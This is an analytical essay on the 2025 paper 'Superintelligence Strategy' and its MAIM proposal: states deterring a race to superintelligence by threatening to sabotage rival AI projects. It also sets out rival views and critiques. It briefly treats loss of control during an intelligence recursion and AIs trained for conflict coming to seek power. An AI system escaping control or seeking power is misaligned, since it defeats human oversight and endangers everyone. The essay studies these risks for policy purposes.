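# "Superintelligence Strategy" by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, and the proposal to deter a race to superintelligence by threat of sabotage

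## The debate before March 2025 and the case against an AI Manhattan Project

*Superintelligence Strategy* is a policy paper on how states should handle the arrival of AI systems far more capable than people. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published it in March 2025. At the time, Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and Wang was chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models. Schmidt was a former chief executive of Google (Nolan 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*). The three argue that no state should start a crash programme to build such a system before anyone else. They propose deterrence by threat of sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), along with nonproliferation and competitiveness.

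"Superintelligence Strategy" defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone had it might gain a strategic monopoly, meaning complete and lasting dominance over all other states, including nuclear powers. Nuclear powers have so far deterred one another through mutual assured destruction (MAD), a stalemate in which a first strike would bring a devastating second strike. A superintelligence that could disable a rival's arsenal, or shield its owner from it, would end that stalemate.

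"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a route to superintelligence through an intelligence recursion, in which many AIs design the next generation autonomously instead of assisting human researchers as they do today. The paper imagines one AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. 10,000 copies of it would supply as much working time as a million human researchers. Experiments still take chips and time, so nobody should expect progress to be a million times faster, but the paper points out that even a tenfold speedup overall would fit a decade of progress into a year. The example does not prove that a recursion would reach tenfold, but it shows how little of the extra labour would have to turn into speed. The paper considers loss of control the default outcome of a recursion run at full speed.

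### The case for a state-led race

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on the Superalignment team at OpenAI, released a book-length manuscript called *Situational Awareness*. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do complex intellectual work at least as well as people, as soon as 2027. Kannegieter (2024), writing in Lawfare, objected that this timetable rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny, but Aschenbrenner's strategic argument does not depend on the date.

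Aschenbrenner's argument in *Situational Awareness* starts from the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours. The war killed 292 people on the coalition side and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. Billions of automated scientists might pack a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be worth as much as the coalition's lead was. Aschenbrenner thinks it would be enough to overcome even a nuclear deterrent. He also thinks China can compete by building more electric power capacity than the United States and by stealing algorithms or model weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model) from badly guarded American companies.

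In the chapter *IV. The Project* of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that the government should be in charge of developing superintelligence. He says that a startup cannot keep out a determined foreign intelligence service, that a chief executive should not have sole command of the most powerful weapon in the world, and that competing companies will be tempted to hurry past safety problems. He expects an arrangement similar to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin and does not insist on nationalisation. A core team of a few hundred researchers would work at a secure location. He calls his main claim descriptive, predicting that the government will step in by 2027 or 2028 whether or not anyone wants it to. He thinks it should start early enough to prepare.

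Safety is part of this case for racing. A country with a two-year lead, unlike one with a two-month lead, could stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure it can trust its systems. Aschenbrenner calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful" because the incentive to cheat would be too strong. Arms control in the 1980s left each side with thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more gained little. If a few months' lead in AI is enough to win, a country that cheats could gain a decisive advantage. He wants the United States to offer China a deal only once the United States is clearly winning, when Beijing would have no better option.

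The idea reached Congress that November, in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Congress created the commission in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. All 12 members voted for the report, and the first of its 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission asked for authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and datacenter companies. It also asked for items in the AI supply chain to receive a "DX rating", the top priority in the system that puts defence orders ahead of other customers' orders. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and that it was critical for the United States to get there first. The recommendation does not address what China might do during the project,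 or the danger of losing control of the result.

### The Manhattan Trap

Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, and Gideon Futerman, of the University of Oxford, took up both omissions a month later in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They accept the racers' premises that superintelligence will give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and concerned mainly with survival. They argue that anyone who believes this should be afraid to race.

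The first danger is war. If Beijing believes that an American superintelligence would cancel its nuclear deterrent, it has reason to risk a limited attack on the project before it succeeds. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not attack, and find a problem with each. China might not have grasped the stakes, but then the United States has nobody to race against. Washington might hide its progress, but energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers would reveal it. Or China might hold back because it expects to win, but then the race is close and the United States does not have Aschenbrenner's two-year lead. Better security helps less than one would hope, because keeping spies out stops a rival from using them to keep pace but gives it more reason to use force.

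If the racers' premise is right, loss of control is also more likely. A system able to overpower every army and every other advanced AI must have pulled ahead very quickly, leaving less time to work out how to control it. Even if the United States did control it, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that the country had over China. That would threaten the liberal democracy the race is meant to defend. Aschenbrenner answers that courts, constitutions and the military chain of command have a far better record than company boards. This is a good argument for giving such power to a government rather than a company, but a weaker argument that existing institutions could restrain whoever holds it.

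Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, in which both sides prefer mutual restraint and race only out of fear that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Read as their text requires, their illustrative payoffs give each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. For a state that thinks its rival is holding back with probability p, restraint is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is better whenever p is above one ninth, so inspections could leave a state with a great deal of doubt and still give it enough reason to hold back.

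The result is sensitive to the value of 2. For a government confident that it can win alone and stay in control, that value might be 12 instead. Racing would then be worth 1 + 11p, which is more than 10p at every value of p, so the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma. The 2 reflects Katzke and Futerman's arguments about war and loss of control, and a government that does not accept them will use a different number.

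Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about inspection. Arms control tends to fail when inspectors must see so much that they learn a state's other secrets. A superintelligence project would need the largest datacenters, which satellites can see, and a state could keep it separate from the AI its economy and army already use, so that inspectors would not need access to those systems. Katzke and Futerman admit that inspection would get harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to do it with far less computing power. They suggest that fear of conflict "may be enforcement enough" against states that cheat. Three months later, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang made a similar fear the centre of their proposal, with much less confidence in treaties.

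### Why the authors expect a Manhattan Project to fail

*Superintelligence Strategy* treats the commission's proposal as the main example of a monopoly strategy. It describes the government sending chips to a compound in the American desert, where leading researchers would build superintelligence to gain a strategic monopoly. Satellites would easily find the compound, and an attacker would have a single target. Much of the talent is Chinese, so the project would have to either rely on nationals of the country it was racing or do without them. China would not wait for the outcome, because an American success would leave it at Washington's mercy and an American loss of control would endanger every state.

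"Superintelligence Strategy" sets out the possible outcomes as a tree. The branches depend on whether China disables the project, whether the United States stays ahead, whether it keeps control of the recursion and whether it gets superintelligence at the end. The typical outcome is extreme escalation, and the worst is that everyone dies. On one branch the project escapes sabotage, outpaces China and stays under control, but never reaches superintelligence. The balance of power barely changes, yet Beijing still treats the attempt as a grave escalation. That outcome assumes how Beijing would interpret an unfinished project, and the tree itself adds no evidence for the assumption.

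"Superintelligence Strategy" describes an AI Manhattan Project in a desert compound that seeks a monopoly on superintelligence. The commission named no site and set no goal of monopoly; it asked for contracts and priority ratings that would go to many companies. Aschenbrenner's version, with its secure location and talk of complete dominance, fits the paper's description much better. Dispersal would help a project survive, because an attacker would have to disable many sites instead of one, but it would do little to hide the project, given the size of the datacenters. The commission also defined AGI as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, and a declared race to own such systems would worry Beijing under any form of contract.

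Aschenbrenner had already warned that states falling behind would have a big incentive to try to disable the leader's superintelligence clusters, and he wanted the government to protect the clusters. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang agree that rivals would be tempted, but disagree with him about whether a long lead and good defences could get the United States to superintelligence despite the threat. "Superintelligence Strategy" makes that look doubtful without ruling it out. It does not rebut his case for government help with security, which does not depend on a bid for monopoly.

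The dispute over Taiwan could make an AI race more dangerous. Aschenbrenner observed that his date for AGI coincided with common estimates of when China would be ready to invade the island. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) later argued that a race would make a Taiwan Strait crisis more likely to escalate into war.

"Superintelligence Strategy" rejects two other strategies more briefly. A hands-off strategy would place no restrictions on AI developers, chip sales or the release of model weights. The paper regards this as no security strategy at all, because it would give dangerous capabilities to everyone, including hostile states and terrorists. A voluntary moratorium would halt development, either immediately or when tests reveal hazardous abilities such as hacking. The paper argues that militaries want exactly those abilities, and that without verification or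 a threat of force, each side would suspect the other of working in secret and would carry on.

This second rejection is sound for a pause that rests on goodwill, but Katzke and Futerman had proposed a treaty with inspections, which states would keep out of fear for themselves. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, also argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium.

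### Whether to alert governments

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote for states, in the language of national security. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* introduced the paper by calling superintelligence inescapably a matter of national security. Hendrycks made the same point on a Lawfare podcast later that month (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*).

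Some people in AI safety had feared that talk of this kind would start a race or speed one up. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) set out this worry early and carefully in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They saw risks both in describing AI development as a race and in an actual race, among them an incentive to cut corners. They wanted people to talk about AI in a way that would encourage collaboration, but they did not ask researchers to hide its importance from officials.

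Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang answer that governments already see AI as a route to military dominance and cannot be kept out. The second claim is hard to dispute, and silence from a few researchers would not have kept anything secret. By March 2025 a congressional commission had called for a race in a public report, and the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, had described the global AI race as the "new Manhattan Project", according to Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025).

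The first claim is shakier. An army can want better drones and faster intelligence analysis without believing in a strategic monopoly. In December 2024, Katzke and Futerman judged that the case for racing to superintelligence had not yet significantly influenced US military and industrial policy, and that most of Washington simply wanted a general technological lead over China. Aschenbrenner also described both governments as still asleep.

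Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces much of Washington's interest in an AI race to technology companies. It names Wang among those who had argued for years that the United States and China are locked in a race that America must win at all costs. If that account is right, Washington is interested in a race partly because people told officials there was one, as those worried about such talk had predicted. It also means that if cautious researchers had kept quiet, they would have left supporters of a race to brief officials.

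The content of a briefing therefore matters more than whether officials get one. A government that learns only what it could gain from superintelligence has a reason to race, but learning how a rival might respond and how easily control could be lost gives it a reason to hold back. Katzke and Futerman's hopes for restraint depend on leaders understanding those risks. But nobody can explain why a rival would attack a datacenter without first explaining how valuable it might be, and an official may well remember only that first part.

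## The strategy of March 2025: deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) look for a way to stop a race to superintelligence that does not depend on the racers trusting each other. Their strategy relies on great powers deterring each other, since each has a lot to lose, and on nonproliferation aimed at terrorists and rogue states. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a LessWrong post introducing the paper, Hendrycks (2025) argues that governments have to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists because nobody can reliably deter them. The third part of the strategy, competitiveness, is about how a country can stay strong while it holds back from superintelligence.

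### The argument for MAIM

The argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction runs as follows:

1. If one state builds superintelligence, the survival of its rivals is in danger whether or not it can control the result.
2. Large AI projects are easy to spy on and disrupt, and protecting them is slow and expensive.
3. States will therefore disable a rival's project if they think it threatens them.
4. A government that expects this will not make a bid for dominance.

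To accept the first premise, which the Center for AI Safety newsletter presents as a dilemma, a government must believe that superintelligence is possible and that its rival's lead would be large. It does not need to know how hard superintelligence is to control. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, stresses that the size of the lead matters, and that reaching some threshold a week early would not make a country supreme.

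In the interview by Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks said AI could weaken a nuclear deterrent, for example by making the oceans transparent enough to find submarines, locating mobile missile launchers, or helping design a missile defence that works. He concedes in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* that getting round nuclear deterrence is "a high bar", but argues that no state will bet its survival on there being no such breakthroughs left to find. He also does not expect every dangerous ability to provoke sabotage. An AI with expert knowledge of viruses would be more useful to terrorists than to a superpower, so he thinks superpowers would cooperate to contain it.

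*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an opinion piece published in TIME the same week as the paper, argues that if China were about to build a self-improving superintelligence, Washington might reasonably threaten cyberattacks on Chinese datacenters. Americans should then expect Xi Jinping to do the same if the United States gets there first. They should also expect it of Vladimir Putin, who has little chance of winning the race and so has even less reason to let another country win.

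*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that AI projects are easy to disrupt. The largest datacenters cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. Most companies have lax security, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. A country could fix some of this, but that would take time and money away from building better AI. Hendrycks doubts that American companies, which depend on Chinese researchers, could keep out Chinese intelligence without losing a large part of their staff.

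Being able to sabotage a project may not be enough to deter it. MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial, which discourages an act by making it likely to fail. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a bid for dominance uses resources worth 1 and gains 20 if it succeeds. If rivals stop it with probability q, its expected value is 20(1 − q) − 1, so the bid is worth making until q reaches 95%. The more a government thinks superintelligence is worth, the more certain sabotage has to be. Deterrence is easier if the government fears losing control, because it will then value success less. Rivals can also add deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm beyond the project's failure. If they inflict a further loss of 20 whenever they stop the bid, its expected value falls to 19 − 40q, and any chance of sabotage above 47.5% is enough to deter it.

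MAIM is quite different from nuclear deterrence. MAD depends on retaliation after an attack, whereas in MAIM a state acts before its rival has finished building anything. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They call the parallel with MAD "pedagogical", and Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he used the acronym largely to allude to MAD. As an example of non-nuclear deterrence, he says that China does not take down the American power grid because the United States would probably do the same in return. That example involves retaliation, so it gives little support to a theory of preemption. Iran is a closer match, though it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

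### A description and a recommendation

Delaney separates two claims that Hendrycks and colleagues defend and that some critics had confused. The descriptive claim is that threats and acts of sabotage will stop any state from building superintelligence alone. The normative claim is that states should preserve this situation and make it more stable, because it is the safest feasible way forward.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang give differing accounts of whether MAIM exists yet. In the paper's abstract they write that it "already" describes the position of the AI superpowers, but in a question-and-answer list they say only that it "may soon exist". According to the TIME article, it will become the default regime as nations wake up to the possibility. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he was describing where the world might be later, and that he did not think the idea was on China's radar.

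The later dates are easier to defend. Datacenters were certainly vulnerable in March 2025, so the conditions for MAIM existed, but vulnerability deters owners only once they expect an attack. If Chinese leaders had not yet considered sabotaging an American project, American leaders had no threat to fear and were not yet deterred.

Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they advocate attacks on other countries' AI projects. This is fair, since a government can threaten sabotage and hope never to carry it out, as nuclear powers do with their missiles. But the strategy does call for governments to prepare for such attacks. The TIME article recommends that the United States expand its cyberattack capabilities, watch rival programmes more closely and make clear that any destabilising project "will provoke retaliation". In the paper's abbreviated argument, states "may threaten to sabotage" a rival's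 project, while in the version in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, they "may preventively sabotage" it. This difference matters less than it seems to, because a threat will not deter anyone for long if the government would never carry it out.

One LessWrong reader, who admired much of the paper, complained that it kept presenting what its authors wanted as inevitable, and that this looked like an attempt at a self-fulfilling prophecy. The complaint has some merit. Deterrence depends on what people expect, so persuading officials in Washington and Beijing that MAIM is the default is one way to make it the default.

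### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder is a list of responses, ordered from mild to severe, that rivals understand in advance. Hendrycks and colleagues propose one that starts with espionage and moves through covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks and physical strikes on datacenters to broader hostilities, which could include threats to things unrelated to AI. They call an attack on a rival's AI project, whether covert or open, a maiming attack.

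Espionage lets a state find out what its rival is doing, which it has to know before deciding whether to disrupt the rival's project. Covert sabotage can delay a project without an open confrontation, but the owner may mistake it for an ordinary technical failure and never learn that the project has alarmed anyone. Open attacks send a clearer message but carry a greater risk of war.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that physical strikes are probably unnecessary. They want states to improve their cyberattacks so that a government trying to stop a project does not have to choose between launching missiles and doing nothing. They most want to deter an intelligence recursion, because it could quickly lead to dominance or loss of control. They would let ordinary AI services and AI-assisted research continue.

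### How to keep the standoff stable

Hendrycks and Khoja call the default outcome "unstructured preemption", in which each state would spy on the others, guess at what it could not see and attack when it became frightened enough. The paper recommends several measures to turn this into stable deterrence, most of them modelled on the management of nuclear weapons.

"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that AI powers start by agreeing on an escalation ladder, so that a government whose datacenter comes under cyberattack will understand the attack as a response to a particular project and not as the opening of a war. Nuclear rivals mapped the steps that could lead to a launch for the same reason. Each side also has to know that the other is willing to act. This makes it important to keep large numbers of AI chips away from reckless regimes and extremists, who might not respond rationally to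 a threat.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also argue that states should leave their AI projects open to attack. The precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences. A country with a good enough shield could strike first without fearing retaliation, so both were safer if both stayed vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues apply the same reasoning to hardening, or protecting AI projects against sabotage, for example by burying datacenters. A rival that sees a datacenter going underground may decide to attack before the work is finished. Even a rumour of hardening could cause alarm, so they favour formal understandings against it.

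The advice to build large datacenters in remote places comes from the nuclear idea of city avoidance. Hendrycks explained it to Frazier and colleagues as a change in targeting, with the superpowers aiming their weapons at military bases instead of cities. For AI, the country building the datacenter would be the one to limit casualties, by choosing a site where an attack would harm few people. Hendrycks wants to keep MAIM from becoming "mutually assured human destruction". Remote sites would make a conflict less deadly, but they would also make an attack easier to order, which makes the threat more credible and may lead states to carry it out more often.

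Inspections would help rivals tell a destabilising project from a datacenter that runs a chatbot. Without them, a frightened state might sabotage both. The paper's model is the Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, just after the Cold War, which let member states fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory. Hendrycks sees it as a case of rivals becoming safer by giving up secrecy.

Photographs can show a missile silo but not what a chip is computing. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore suggest using AIs as inspectors. An AI could examine a project's code on site and report only whether the project complies with the rules, so that no other secrets would leave the site. They call this "speculative but increasingly plausible". One commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* pointed out that such an inspector would have to be reliable even against a government that knows how it works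 and controls its inputs. This is a serious technical problem, and Hendrycks himself calls for more work on verification.

Joint off-switches would go further, letting rivals halt a project without attacking it. Rivals would need to trust the mechanism a great deal, since each would give the other some power over its most valuable machines.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaties, while more stable forms include verification and enforcement. They think the minimal forms can lead to the more stable ones, because a government that can threaten a rival's project can use the threat to demand inspections. Katzke and Futerman hoped that states would choose restraint once they understood the risks, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to accept monitoring only if refusing is dangerous.

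### The way out

Hendrycks and colleagues want the standoff to end eventually, and they leave open the possibility of superintelligence. They hope that AI will make countries richer, that richer countries will gain more from trading with one another, and that tensions will ease. States could then attempt a slow intelligence recursion under multilateral supervision, with little tolerance for risk and an agreement on how to share the benefits. In his interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks placed this "much later on".

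MAIM could therefore give researchers time to learn how to control more capable systems, and governments time to build the institutions that would supervise them. "Superintelligence Strategy" gives much less detail about this stage than about the standoff. Members of a joint project would need to agree on when a system is safe enough to continue and on what happens if one of them wants to leave. Threats of sabotage could help enforce such an agreement, but the members would still have to negotiate it.

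Détente is also uncertain. Growth might make leaders more careful about a conflict that would endanger it, or it might pay for larger armies and make countries that are behind more anxious. The outcome would depend a good deal on how evenly the gains were spread between countries, which MAIM does not determine.

### Nonproliferation

The paper models its nonproliferation measures on those for weapons of mass destruction, where states control the materials, secrets and services that could help someone build a weapon. For AI, the materials are high-end chips. An article in TIME said governments should treat chips "more like uranium", record where each one goes, strengthen export controls and require built-in limits on what the chips may do. Federal agencies would have the authority to shut down smuggling routes. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks adds geolocation, which would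 let a chip report its location.

Hendrycks argues that great powers would find this kind of control attractive. The United States wants Russia to keep track of its fissile material, because neither country gains if terrorists get hold of it, and the same should be true of chips. This argument supports controls that keep chips from terrorists and rogue states, but not controls that keep them from China, which would have no reason to help enforce them. Hendrycks calls controls aimed at China "worth considering" but says the paper concentrates on rogue actors.

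In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety says that developers should guard model weights like classified intelligence. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's supervision, alter it and pass it on, and nobody can reliably recover every copy.

AI companies also need safeguards in the services they sell, just as a DNA synthesis company checks each order against known pathogens and refuses the dangerous ones. An AI company can detect and refuse requests for help with a biological weapon. Hendrycks, who advises the AI company xAI, told Frazier and colleagues that testing a model for such misuse before release takes about a week and that adding the safeguards is fairly easy. He was talking about chatbots, and he expected a harder trade-off between safety and speed for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf.

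These safeguards depend on the company keeping the weights private. Once it publishes them, users can remove the protections and run the model on their own machines. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want to prohibit the release of weights for AIs with expert-level skill in virology. This is much narrower than a ban on all open-weight models, and unlike with many other proposed limits, a superpower gives up very little by accepting it. Hendrycks compares the common interest in this limit to the one behind the Biological Weapons Convention, since biological weapons are more useful to weaker actors than to states that already have nuclear arsenals.

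### Competitiveness

A country that stays out of a race for superintelligence still has to worry about its economy and its army. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he did not expect companies to slow down voluntarily and wanted to channel competition into areas such as robotics, AI chips and drones. He compared this to the later Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union remained rivals but no longer tried to regain a nuclear monopoly.

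The most urgent weakness is the United States' reliance on Taiwan for its AI chips, because a Chinese invasion or blockade could cut off the supply. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making high-end chips in the United States, securing a supply of drones, and using AI carefully in military command. A war over Taiwan would be terrible even if the United States had its own factories, but it would still have a supply of new chips.

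For domestic policy, "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends legal duties for AI agents, such as taking reasonable care not to harm the public and being loyal to the person they work for. Hendrycks gave Frazier and colleagues the example of a user who tells an agent to harass someone or hack a computer. The company that built the agent and ran it on its own servers might claim it had nothing to do with the result. He expects tort law, under which people can sue for harm, to make companies watch their agents more closely, and he thinks the extra cost is reasonable. The paper also recommends that governments help people through rapid automation and use AI to make better decisions, since mass unemployment or badly informed leaders could destabilise a country even without a foreign attack.

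### Where the parts fit and where they conflict

Chip tracking keeps AI away from terrorists and helps states see where a large project might be under way, which makes surprise less likely and supports deterrence. Competitiveness makes restraint easier to accept at home, because leaders can point to factories and drones as evidence that they haven't given up.

Strict export controls on chips also aim to keep a rival behind, while deterrence works best when no great power feels that it is falling hopelessly behind. China could threaten an American project without having equal chips, so a commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* went too far in concluding that MAIM implies letting China buy the newest ones. But if the controls succeed, Beijing has less hope of catching up and more reason to consider sabotage. Domestic chip factories can also weaken deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja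 list fragile supply chains among the reasons that AI projects are easy to disrupt, and a country that makes its own chips is removing one of those weaknesses.

The clearest conflict is over security. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to protect their weights against terrorists and criminals, but not so well that a superpower can no longer see what the companies are doing. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks says he wants companies to reach security level SL3 or SL4, which would stop non-state groups and disloyal employees. He considers SL5, which would stop a leading state, much less important. When Frazier took his account of weak security as advice that companies should fix it, Hendrycks corrected him, saying that protection against superpowers would take many years, weaken American companies and make the situation less stable.

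Limiting security so that rivals can still spy on a project makes sense for deterrence, because a rival that can see the project has less reason to imagine the worst. But it creates a problem for nonproliferation. A state that can spy on a company may also be able to copy its weights, which would then be only as safe as that state's own security. The theft could even ease tension between the two powers by narrowing the gap between them, but it would give terrorists another place to steal from. It would also be hard to stop at the intended level of security. Limiting access to the weights and vetting staff more carefully would make espionage harder for everyone, and a rival that lost its view of a project could mistake ordinary precautions for hardening.

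## Objections and the authors' reply, March to September 2025

On 13 March, the American research organisation RAND published one of the earliest critiques of MAIM, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, built on RAND's points and compared MAIM with nuclear deterrence condition by condition. In April, David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tested MAIM against a checklist from deterrence theory. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, published the essay in a series whose authors speak only for themselves.

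Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September in AI Frontiers, a publication that Hendrycks edits and the Center for AI Safety funds. They agree with the critics about many of the dangers, and disagree mostly about whether MAIM causes them.

### Red lines

A red line is an act that a state has signalled will trigger its response. Wildeford and Delaney see no event in AI development as hard to mistake as a nuclear launch. If American systems improve a little every month, China has no obvious month in which to object. Strategists call it salami slicing when a rival makes a large gain through steps that are each too small to fight over.

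In a post on X that Abecassis quotes, Hendrycks gave an intelligence recursion as an example of a red line. He expected a recursion to take months and to be visible from outside. Abecassis replies that this is the last possible moment to react. MAIM permits AIs that write software on their own, which are only a short step from AIs that do AI research on their own. An earlier line would also be hard to draw, because a model that programs better will usually be better at AI research, whatever its developer intended. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they often make it more capable after the main training is over.

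Abecassis would therefore draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in datacenters, which are easier to monitor. But such a regime would hold back advanced AI as a whole and delay some of its benefits, whereas MAIM is meant to stop only the most dangerous projects.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time between a recursion and superintelligence at months to years, which would give rivals time to intervene. If that turns out to be too late, inspections could support an earlier threshold. They also deny that deterrence needs precise thresholds. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. They add that laws requiring "reasonable" behaviour work without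 defining the term, but concede that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not deter anyone.

The reply shows that a line can be blurred and still deter, but its examples differ from AI research. Everyone will know that an attack on a power grid has happened, even if they disagree about how severe it was. Research may become automated without any such event. A company that keeps a few people on hand to approve its AIs' experiments could say that its research is not fully autonomous, and it would be right by the paper's definition. Courts settle disagreements about what "reasonable" means, but the United States and China have no court to decide whether a recursion has begun.

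### Visibility

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, argued in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that even a clear line is no use to a government that cannot see when its rival crosses it. A government might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss an important new design for AI models and do nothing until it was too late.

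Arnold thinks MAIM relies too much on watching chips, computing power and datacenters, because better algorithms also matter and satellites cannot photograph them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than leading American ones, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to follow, or be spread across many companies and sites. Spying raises tensions too, since an agent who can measure a rival's progress can often steal the work.

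The DeepSeek case is good evidence that intelligence agencies can miss a gain in efficiency. It is weaker evidence that they would miss a recursion, because thousands of AI systems doing research at once would need many chips. But a datacenter running these systems may look much like one running chatbots, so a rival could not tell from the chips alone whether to worry.

The paper's remedy is for states to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs a red line it can monitor before it can make a believable threat, but it needs the threat to win the inspections that would let it monitor the line. He suggests the way out would be to threaten things with no clear link to dangerous AI, such as other AI projects or assets outside AI, but states have good reason to resist such blackmail.

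Hendrycks and Khoja do not address the circularity directly, but their account suggests an answer. They describe deterrence as starting with what each state can do alone and growing into a system of verification. Ordinary spying might give a government enough evidence for a rough first threat, which could win a limited inspection, which would make the next threat more precise. This works only if the spying is good enough to begin with, and Arnold judges that China can spy on badly guarded American companies more easily than the United States can spy on Chinese ones. The United States would then need inspections more than China would, but have weaker evidence with which to demand them.

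### Whether sabotage can stop a project

MAIM relies mainly on denial, and Abecassis doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project. A developer whose training run is sabotaged can go back to an earlier version and lose only some time. He says Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. AI chips are of different kinds and have different operators, so he expects an attack on them to cause a slowdown at most.

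Abecassis also draws on tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments and companies in an imagined crisis. In two of these, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both sides slowed down but continued. He had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, though he calls this a limited sample.

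Neither piece of evidence is strong. Stuxnet was one covert operation against a different kind of machine, and the share of machines an attack damages is a poor measure of how long it delays a programme. A game reflects what its designers and players already believe about sabotage. The games do show that people who think about the problem can easily imagine the race slowing rather than stopping.

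The other critics reach similar conclusions for different reasons. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr later restated RAND's objection that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney point out that owners can rebuild datacenters and move training elsewhere. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect better chips and algorithms to keep reducing the computing power a given system needs, until developers can surpass today's most advanced systems without huge datacenters. They think deterrence could slow progress for a while but not stop it permanently.

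Hendrycks and Khoja accept a time limit on MAIM. They want it to hold for "some years", until states can move to something easier to verify, and sabotage that only delays a project could be enough for that. A reader who defended MAIM in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay added that the danger to a state comes from the gap between its AI and its rival's, so an attack succeeds if it keeps the gap small. On this view, even stealing a rival's model weights is a kind of maiming attack.

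This defence is reasonable, but it means MAIM offers only delay, which a government may decide to put up with. The extra time would help researchers working out how to control advanced AI, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that states in a long standoff would train their AIs to prevail over powerful enemies, which could encourage the AIs to seek power. They add that states might train AIs this way even without a long standoff, and they leave open which effect is larger.

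### Whether the threat costs enough

Rehman and colleagues argue that even if sabotage works, it might not deter anyone, because a state that halts its own programme bears "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack". The state loses its programme either way, so it may as well try to build superintelligence.

RAND's point helps explain why denial has to be very reliable when the prize is large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence is worth 100, trying to build it takes resources worth 10, and sabotage succeeds with probability p. Racing then has an expected value of 90 − 100p, which is positive if p is below 0.9. A state that races risks only the 10, because it would not have gained the 100 by holding back.

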